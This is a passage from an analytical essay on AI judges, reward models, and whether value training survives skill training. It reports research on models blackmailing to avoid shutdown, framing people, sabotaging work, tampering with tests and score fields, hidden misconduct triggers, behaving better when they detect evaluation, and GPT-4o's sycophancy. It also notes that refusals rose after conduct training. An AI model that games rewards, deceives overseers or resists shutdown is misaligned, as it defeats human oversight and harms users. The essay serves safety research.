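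The trained policy's replies had become more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on avoiding a fault or on the judge confirming that a claim was true. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer replies contained more claims, including more false ones. They did not test whether changing the weights would solve the problem. Models supplied both sets of verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

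### Judges that reason before scoring

Running an ordinary reward model again on the same reply adds no information because the score does not change, but a generative reward model writes an assessment that can differ each time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) takes advantage of this variation by using more computing power on each judgement. According to the *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the model first writes principles suited to the prompt and then uses them to criticise the replies, and a program extracts scores from the critique. The model repeats this several times, and a vote combines the results. A second reward model can discard poor critiques before the vote.

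The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) instead compares two replies on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, then chooses one. Developers can train judges like these with RLVR when the pair of replies already has a trusted label to check the verdict against. If that label is a person's choice, training also rewards the judge for matching the person's mistakes.

More computation at this stage has brought modest gains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding the second reward model to a 27-billion-parameter generative judge raised its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2% on human chat preferences and from 60.4% to 63.2% on questions with correct answers. Accuracy stayed at 58.0% on choosing the most harmless reply, the test closest to values.

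### People and models labelling together

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, the reward-model project from July 2025 whose labelling costs appeared earlier, used people to guide AI labellers. It began with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. The first stage repeated these steps eight times:

1. People labelled a small "gold" set. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.
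2. The team trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the gold set to find its weak spots.
3. For each weak spot, a program retrieved similar unlabelled pairs. If the reward model had chosen the wrong reply, the program retrieved up to eight. If it had given the right reply a probability *p* above 0.5, the program retrieved 8(1 − *p*), rounded up. A probability of 0.7 led to three new pairs and a probability of 0.95 to one.
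4. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples with human labels, and the team combined their verdicts.

This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage needed no further human work. It kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with the reward models and sent doubtful ones to the language models. The final set contained 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

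The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. In an early version, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while scores kept rising as the team added curated pairs. The lack of further improvement on subjective tests with more forum votes is therefore weak evidence of a general ceiling. But these scores measure accuracy, and in other experiments a more accurate judge did not always train a better policy.

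The team also compared labelling methods in the first round. Filtering the data with AI labels alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human labelling improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. This guidance improved AI labelling, but the experiment does not show that guided AI labels were better than human ones. The advantage of guided AI labels was that the team could produce millions of them.

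AI assistance also helped the people. Their labels added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two replies, 1.1 points when they had notes from a language model on what to look for, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants.

### Why consistency is not validity

AI labels are usually more consistent than human ones. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students and six language models to choose between replies to 300 Chinese prompts. Pairs of students agreed 77% to 80% of the time, and pairs of models 90% to 96%. A student and a model agreed 74% to 90% of the time. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences.

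High agreement among the models doesn't establish this, because judges that always chose the longer reply would agree 100% of the time while measuring only length. The models also had an advantage because each compared every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the scores, whereas the students judged each pair once and could declare a tie.

These figures suggest that the models shared some errors. If each pair has one better reply and all errors are independent, the students' average agreement of 78% implies that each student was right about 88% of the time. The average agreement of 83% between students and models then implies that each model was right about 94% of the time. Two such models should agree on 88% of pairs, but the average was 93%. The estimate is rough, partly because of the ties, but it suggests that the models shared some preferences that the students did not have.

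### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Averaging several judges removes errors only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

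*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many similar judges a developer added, the figure could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best single member. Nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On a test of preferences between replies, the nine judges again carried about as much information as two independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By a rough estimate, ten human labels carried as much information as four to six independent votes.

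Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models averaged 92% accuracy on a general test of reward models, but together they were worth only 1.4 effective votes. On human preferences about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and they were still worth 1.4 effective votes. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of leading ones increased the number of effective votes and raised the majority vote's accuracy on safety from 67.3% to 71.3%.

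Wrong human labels could account for some of this correlation. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to make the same mistake, and as judges become more accurate, such labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker models, but those models made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels would have made little difference.

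Judges may also favour replies in their own style. As a precaution, *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined several models' verdicts, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* chose its reference judge from a different model family than the training judges. These precautions don't measure the bias, and they cannot remove a bias that all the models share.

### Judges facing a stronger policy

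A fixed judge can become less reliable as the replies improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) held constant a judge that had no reference answers and varied the strength of the model that wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers the judge rejected fell from 68% for the weakest models to 17% for the strongest. Even if the judge had accepted every right answer from the strongest models, its J would have been at most 0.17, close to zero, where a reward carries no information. The judge probably missed more mistakes because those of strong models are harder to spot. However, the experiment compared separate models and did not follow one policy through training.

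During training, the policy can also learn to fool the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to earn rewards with empty replies or little more than a stock opening phrase. Reasoning judges only partly prevent this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with a much larger reference judge, but they did so with formulaic replies that did not help the user. One small policy outscored several leading models on a popular creative-writing test that also uses a language-model judge. A second judge may therefore miss the same problem as the first.

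These errors are exploitable, so collecting more verdicts from the same judge will not average them out. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write replies, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same replies without the rubric. That likelihood rose while the policy was learning to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weaker judge, the likelihood stopped rising around when the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward kept climbing.

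### What people still supply

AI feedback costs much less than human feedback. In the experiments with reasoning judges, each run used 32 graphics processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge for about 120 hours, and scored at least 1.2 million replies. If a processor costs $2 an hour, the judge cost at most about $0.006 per reply, compared with the $0.47 per human comparison estimated earlier. At that price, a developer can score every new reply instead of relying on a fixed set of comparisons.

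People still have to choose the principles and state them correctly. Mistakes in the instructions can do more damage than omissions. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rubric's items cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving items out did much less harm.

People also have to check that the judge applies the principles as they intended. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) did this for a system that writes reports on data, comparing four experts' rankings of sample reports with those of three AI judges. On one dataset, the best judge had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55 with the experts, which means that it put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The team used the judge to select reports, not to train a policy. Training a policy against the judge would have exploited its mistakes more.

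The accuracy a judge needs for training is uncertain. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, while those at or below 81% made it worse than before training. The tasks differ, but the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested reached 92% only on the general test and scored below 81% on safety preferences.

Checking also becomes harder to automate as models improve. An AI judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed to evaluate a model. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce that number by more than half.

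## Experiments on how values are trained and whether they survive skill training

AI feedback makes value training cheaper, but whether it can keep up with skill training also depends on how much of it a model needs. The third premise is that developers can train values only through preference comparisons, and the fourth is that value training must grow with skill training. Two views of what a model learns lead to different predictions about the fourth. On the compact view, good conduct is a general trait, and a model that learns it from a little data will show it in new situations. On the coverage view, a model learns how to behave in particular kinds of situation, and developers have to teach it again for each new kind that skill training introduces. If a developer doubled the variety of tasks in skill training, the old value data would still be enough on the compact view, but the model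 would need about twice as much on the coverage view.

Recent experiments contradict the third premise as worded, because developers have improved models' behaviour broadly with written advice, documents and rubric-scored conversations. The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. What models learn from small amounts of well-chosen data can generalise widely, and in the few direct tests, ordinary skill training eroded values only slightly. But skill training on flawed rewards can teach models to misbehave. It can also make them more likely to detect tests, which weakens nearly all of this evidence.

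### Advice that carried over to actions

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's blackmail to a gap in its value training, which had consisted mostly of chat conversations without tools. In the scenario, the model instead acts on its own and can send emails.

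The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, each of which gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with replies that avoid the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
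| Similar scenarios, with replies that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% result is surprisingly poor, since all of the roughly 10,000 transcripts showed the assistant resisting a temptation very like the ones in the tests. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even worse. The researchers think this model was poor at scoring conduct in such a setting. They got much better results by telling Claude to think about honesty and openness while it wrote the replies, then deleting these instructions before training.

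In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Claude wrote the conversations from sections of its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. It then rewrote each reply with the relevant section in view. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the replies.

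The advice also generalised better. On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

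These results fit the coverage view when the examples only show good behaviour, and the compact view when they also explain the reasons for it. They also count against the third premise, because nobody had to compare replies to produce the advice. However, Sonnet 4 had already been through RLHF, and the Claude model that wrote the advice had learned some of its judgement from human feedback. The three million tokens therefore improved the values of an already trained model rather than teaching it a full set.

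### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents that resemble ordinary pre-training text, then fine-tuned it on general chat transcripts. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A large mixture of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) whose characters showed good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

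Four versions of a smaller model later went through the same reinforcement learning (RL), and the three that had trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage. But this RL rewarded harmless conduct, so the experiment shows that the documents combine well with further value training, not that their effects survive skill training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward it.

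In another experiment, the researchers took chat-based training on harmful requests and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions. The user's requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but scores on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster than with plain chat. The model apparently needed value training that looked somewhat like agentic work, but didn't need to practise agentic tasks. If this holds more widely, value data must become more varied as skill training spreads to new settings, but it can remain much smaller than the skill data.

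### Rewarding good conduct in one subject

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested generalisation with RL instead of examples. They had a language model write difficult conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 subjects. Each conversation had a rubric for scoring the reply. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial cited in an earlier reply is real. The new reply gains points for withdrawing the claim and loses points for inventing another citation.

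The researchers replaced 5% of a standard RL data mixture with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one trained on only the standard data with the same compute, then repeated the experiment with different replacements.

| What replaced 5% of the standard data | Result compared with standard data alone |
|---|---|
| Conversations in all subjects, with rewards for good conduct | Better on 44 of 53 tests, by 9.1 points on average across all 53 |
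| Health conversations only, with rewards for good conduct | Better on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average across all 19 |
| Conversations in all subjects except health and science, with rewards for good conduct | Better on health and mental-health tests |
| Conversations in all subjects, with rewards for general helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 tests |

The model trained on health conversations also cheated less at programming. On coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is some of the best evidence for the compact view, because neither the subject nor the type of misconduct matched the training data. The helpfulness result shows that the reward mattered more than the choice of conversations. It also suggests that training a model to give replies users find helpful will not, by itself,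 make it honest in other settings.

Part of the improvement came from caution. The model trained on all subjects refused 23.9% of requests in the conduct tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused. It also matched or beat the standard model on science, maths and programming.

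If good conduct were a single trait, models that do well on one test of it should do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues found only a weak tendency for this among OpenAI's models, with an average rank correlation of 0.107 between tests. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Good conduct therefore seems to have some shared basis, but a model's score on one test poorly predicts its score on another.

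The experiment does not show how value training should grow. The researchers kept its share at 5% and did not test whether a smaller share would be enough or whether a longer run would need a larger one. Even with the share fixed at 5%, a run ten times as long would include ten times as much value training. That increase would be feasible, but it would still be the kind of growth predicted in the fourth premise.

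### Documents followed by skill training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, put value training before skill training, whereas the Jagadeesh experiment ran them together. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and trained two versions of it on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that face a temptation. The AIs behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. A third version skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and RLVR on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

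| Type of test | Good documents compared with bad documents | Documents of either kind compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions similar to the documents | Good documents led to better scores | Good documents helped and bad ones did harm |
| Chat (7 tests) | Similar on five, with one win each on the other two | As good or better on every test |
| Agentic tasks | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

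The documents therefore had a lasting effect on questions close to their subject. In chat, stories about bad AIs helped about as much as stories about good ones, perhaps because both drew the model's attention to the issue. OpenAI also says such documents might make models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved. On agentic tasks, where misconduct could do more harm, the documents made no consistent difference. This pattern fits the coverage view.

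The number of tokens is also a poor measure of value training. OpenAI used more than 100 times as many tokens as Anthropic's advice dataset contained, with much less effect. OpenAI's documents may have been less useful because they mostly described an AI's choice in a narrow range of scenarios. Anthropic also wrote its documents around a detailed account of one character. But the models and later training differed too, so comparing the two results can't establish which difference caused the gap.

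The same experiment gives some evidence against the fourth premise. As RLVR continued, scores improved on every chat test except the one for blackmail, although the training did not reward good conduct. Skill training can therefore improve some measures of conduct, perhaps because a more capable model better understands what a situation requires.

### What skill training does to existing values

The most direct test of the fourth premise is to train a model to behave well, train it further on skills, and measure its conduct again. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes such a test, which Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with OpenAI. The researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions,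 such as lying, sabotaging work or secretly breaking rules, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Further training in skills such as coding more than doubled o4-mini's rate, from 0.3% to 0.8%, though this undid only about 6% of the improvement. The model also began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. One measurement isn't enough to tell whether more skill training would have raised the rate further. If each similar round added half a percentage point, a developer would need to repeat the value training from time to time, but if the rate settled near 0.8%, one round of value training might be enough.

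Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found no loss of safety on average after RLVR. They gave models harmful requests before and after training on maths or code, and another model scored the replies from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). RLVR changed the average score by −0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it by 0.828. The share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

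Individual models differed from the average. Several models in the RLVR group were already unsafe before RLVR, including a maths model that gave harmful replies to 62.6% of requests in the largest test. The safest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from 9.9% to 15.7% on the same test of 1,000 requests, a rise well outside the margin of error, but changed little on the four smaller tests. Two models that started from the same point and were trained on worked solutions reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so RLVR did far less damage.

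Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let *s* be the probability that a given style of reply is safe, and *g* the probability that the verifier accepts it. If training finds the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the share of safe replies to a prompt changes by at most

|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*], where *w* = exp(*g*/β)

The covariance and the average are over the starting policy's replies. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. On a harmful request, the verifier never gives a reward, so *g* is always zero and the formula predicts no change.

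However, the formula treats each prompt separately, while real training on maths changes parameters that the model also uses to answer harmful requests. This sharing is how ordinary RLVR could worsen calibration on other sets of questions in the experiments by Damani and colleagues. Even under the formula, safety has little protection when it conflicts with success. With a β of 0.001, the value used for the 32-billion-parameter model, a style of reply that succeeds one percentage point more often than another gains a weight e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. If a careless style were slightly better at passing the tests, the ideal policy would use it almost exclusively.

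### Flawed rewards that teach misconduct

Safety and success do conflict when an environment contains a loophole. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) trained models in four games with different flaws. The models learned to behave safely only in test-like situations, to overstate how often their answers were right, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to tamper with an exposed score field. Their measured performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only that number could miss the problem. Some of the tricks transferred to other tasks in limited ways. In several cases, tricks learned through RL were harder to remove than the same tricks learned by copying another model.

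*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reported a more worrying form of transfer. The researchers gave a model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL in real coding environments where those methods worked. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding: it cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims. If this happens generally, the compact view would be a problem for developers, because one kind of loophole in skill training could damage a model's values in every area.

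Golechha, Black and Bloom found that cheating spread less to other misconduct when they repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that most of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct was inconsistent. The highest combined misconduct rate in the main experiments with documents was 12.8%, largely because of one test in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. In a second run, the same model did so 39% of the time.

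Yudelson and Ivanov let two large open models discover ways to cheat on their own in more varied coding environments. Both models came to cheat often, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Yet they showed almost no misconduct in tests of character or in the agentic tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. During one run, the researchers inserted an emphatic instruction never to cheat. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, because the reward still favoured it. The models broke that instruction repeatedly without becoming worse in other ways.

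The documents may explain part of the difference, because text that describes cheating as one recognisable habit could lead a model to associate cheating with a bad character. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone, before any RL, increased misconduct in two of their four models. But their models also showed some wider misconduct when the information came only from a prompt, so documents can't be the full explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied environments teach a model separate tricks, while a few simple tricks that always work encourage a more general change. They also accept that their training may have been too weak to produce the effect.

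Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built maths tasks in which a model could either solve the problem or cheat by tampering with its test. When just 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed tampering, models learned to do it. The behaviour returned during later RL, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers who fine-tune on another model's solutions could pass on such behaviour without noticing.

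These studies change what the fourth premise should claim. The harm came from rewards that the model could earn dishonestly, and a model trained with a sound verifier could presumably gain the same skills without that harm. The need for value training would then grow with the number of undetected loopholes, which may or may not grow with compute. There is a real risk that loopholes will increase, since developers add environments to keep skill training going and agentic environments are hard to check. But better verifiers would reduce that risk, just as more value training would.

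### Remedies that can leave triggers behind

Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that stopped wider misconduct in the Anthropic study:

- preventing the model from cheating;
- using more varied situations in safety training with RLHF;
- telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting works by giving the model permission to cheat during training. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training on the cheating is less likely to make it generally disobedient.

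Two of these measures can hide misconduct instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI models on a mixture of ordinary good conversations and code with deliberate security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave bad answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answer inside a code template. The good examples had taught the model to behave well in ordinary chat, but the flawed code still made it behave badly when prompts looked like code.

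Training on good conversations after the flawed code, instead of alongside it, left much less bad behavior. With 10,000 good conversations, the rate of bad answers was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the template. Inoculation prompts also became triggers for bad behavior. Models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers, behaved normally without that prompt. With the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's replies and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. RL trains a model on its own replies, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to inoculation during RL.

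Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad data, much of it at far higher concentrations than a developer would knowingly allow. Their results still support the coverage view in one important respect, because value training in one kind of conversation only partly changed behaviour in another. MacDiarmid and colleagues had similarly found that, after RLHF, their model behaved well in some contexts and badly in others. A developer therefore needs to test a model in settings that resemble its skill training, where bad habits are most likely to remain.

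### Models that recognise tests

Every result so far depends on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that anti-scheming training made models more likely to state explicitly in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. They also varied this reasoning in o3 and found that thoughts about being evaluated caused it to take fewer covert actions.

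The models' stated awareness of being tested can't account for all of the improvement. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every sample where it mentioned a test, that would explain at most 4.5 points of the drop in its covert action rate from 13% to 0.4%. For o4-mini, the same assumption would explain up to 5.5 of 8.4 points. A model may also recognise a test without writing it down, and these figures don't show how much of the improvement that could explain.

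Test awareness can also rise without value training. In an experimental OpenAI run that trained only capabilities, the share of samples with explicit test awareness rose from 2.0% early in training to 20.6% late. Skill training can therefore make values harder to measure even if it does not make them worse. This problem differs from the one in the fourth premise, and more value training would not solve it.

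Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied the same run with a method that doesn't depend on what a model writes about tests. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second set reverses these roles. A model that cares only about its developers' wishes should be more honest after reading the first set, while one that cares about reward should be more honest after reading the second.

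In the test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also measured harmless choices of coding style in 14 environments at four stages of the run. On average, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Its choices among the other three changed comparatively little.

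Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that a late model had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient. The run included no safety training, so the experiment shows what skill training can create in a model without trained values, but not whether it would overcome existing ones. Even so, a model like the late one could pass an honesty test because it believed the test rewarded honesty.

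This possibility also affects the more reassuring results on cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct, but their models pursued reward more often in tests where the scoring was easy to guess. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to one of the same open models, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version of it that others had trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat. A model can therefore look harmless in a test with no obvious reward and still misbehave when doing so would earn one.

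Models have more difficulty recognising tests based on real conversations as tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 tests, 16 of them built from OpenAI's production data. Their model beat the standard one on 14 of those 16, and the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. Some of the larger gain may come from the model recognising that it was being tested, although the 16 tests also measure different things and may have left less room to improve. The gain on the 16 tests makes it unlikely that the model had learned only to perform well on artificial tests.

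Neither approach yet shows conclusively what value training changes. Researchers could help find out by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to one model before and after training it on advice, principles or good conduct. If the model kept its promises after training, even when it believed the grader would reward breaking them, the training would have changed more than the model's beliefs about what earns a reward.

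## Evidence from released models and developers' reports

Most of the earlier experiments used small models or short training runs. Developers spend far more on the models they release, so these models help test the first premise, that skills keep improving, and the fourth, that skill training creates a growing need for value training. Released models have kept gaining skill, and on several tests the newest ones misbehave less than their predecessors. But developers change the data, the amount of training and the safeguards together, and outsiders see only the finished model, so they can't tell from these results how much each change contributed.

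### Published figures on RL compute

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone. According to Khatri and colleagues, its reinforcement learning (RL) took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pre-training. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. A tenfold increase from DeepSeek's level would bring RL to 37.5% of pre-training compute, and a second would bring it to 3.75 times pre-training compute. Ord argued that each further increase is very expensive by that point.

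The longest ScaleRL run also took 100,000 GPU-hours, on newer chips. The best public evidence for predictable gains therefore covers compute budgets similar to DeepSeek's in early 2025, but probably not those of the largest developers today.

Skills have kept growing since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models solve maths problems without writing out steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. Nobody can place such results on a scaling curve without matching compute figures, so they are better evidence that gains continue than that gains are predictable.

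Very little of this information separates verifiable rewards from preferences. DeepSeek's report on R1 comes closest, but it gives the number of steps that used preference-based rewards, not their compute, and a step of long maths solutions can take much more compute than a step of short chat replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's rewards reflect whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave. It says the relative weights of these rewards shape the finished model but doesn't give the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these disclosures whether value training has grown along with skill training, which they would need to know to test the fourth premise.

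### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

ScaleRL's curves describe tasks with answer keys, and two analyses from November 2026 suggest that progress on other tasks has been slower. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

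Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and were poor at identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, and a judge with that bias would reward the wrong replies when giving AI feedback.

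These results fit the view that skills grow fastest where a program can check them. Picking out the key findings of a study is a skill that is hard to check, so the results are not evidence about values. A single round of tests also doesn't show that the gap is growing. The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark scores may be more informative. It suggests that developers can improve open-ended work in ways that don't show up in benchmark scores, and preference training could be one of them.

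### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update gave users' preferences more weight by adding a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift.

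OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had passed OpenAI's review. The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. It later said that this was the wrong decision, and that it would test for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

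The ratings were biased in a direction that the policy could exploit, and more ratings of the same kind would have had the same bias. Feedback was not scarce, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The episode therefore supports the second premise's claim about error but not its claim about cost. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the replies.

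*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If that is right, better-designed human feedback might have prevented the problem. For example, OpenAI could have asked people some weeks later whether the advice had helped them.

OpenAI did not disclose its primary reward signal, so the episode can't be treated as a comparison of preferences with verifiable rewards. That signal may also have come from human judgements, in which case one preference signal had been limiting the faults of another.

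### Cheating rates across released models

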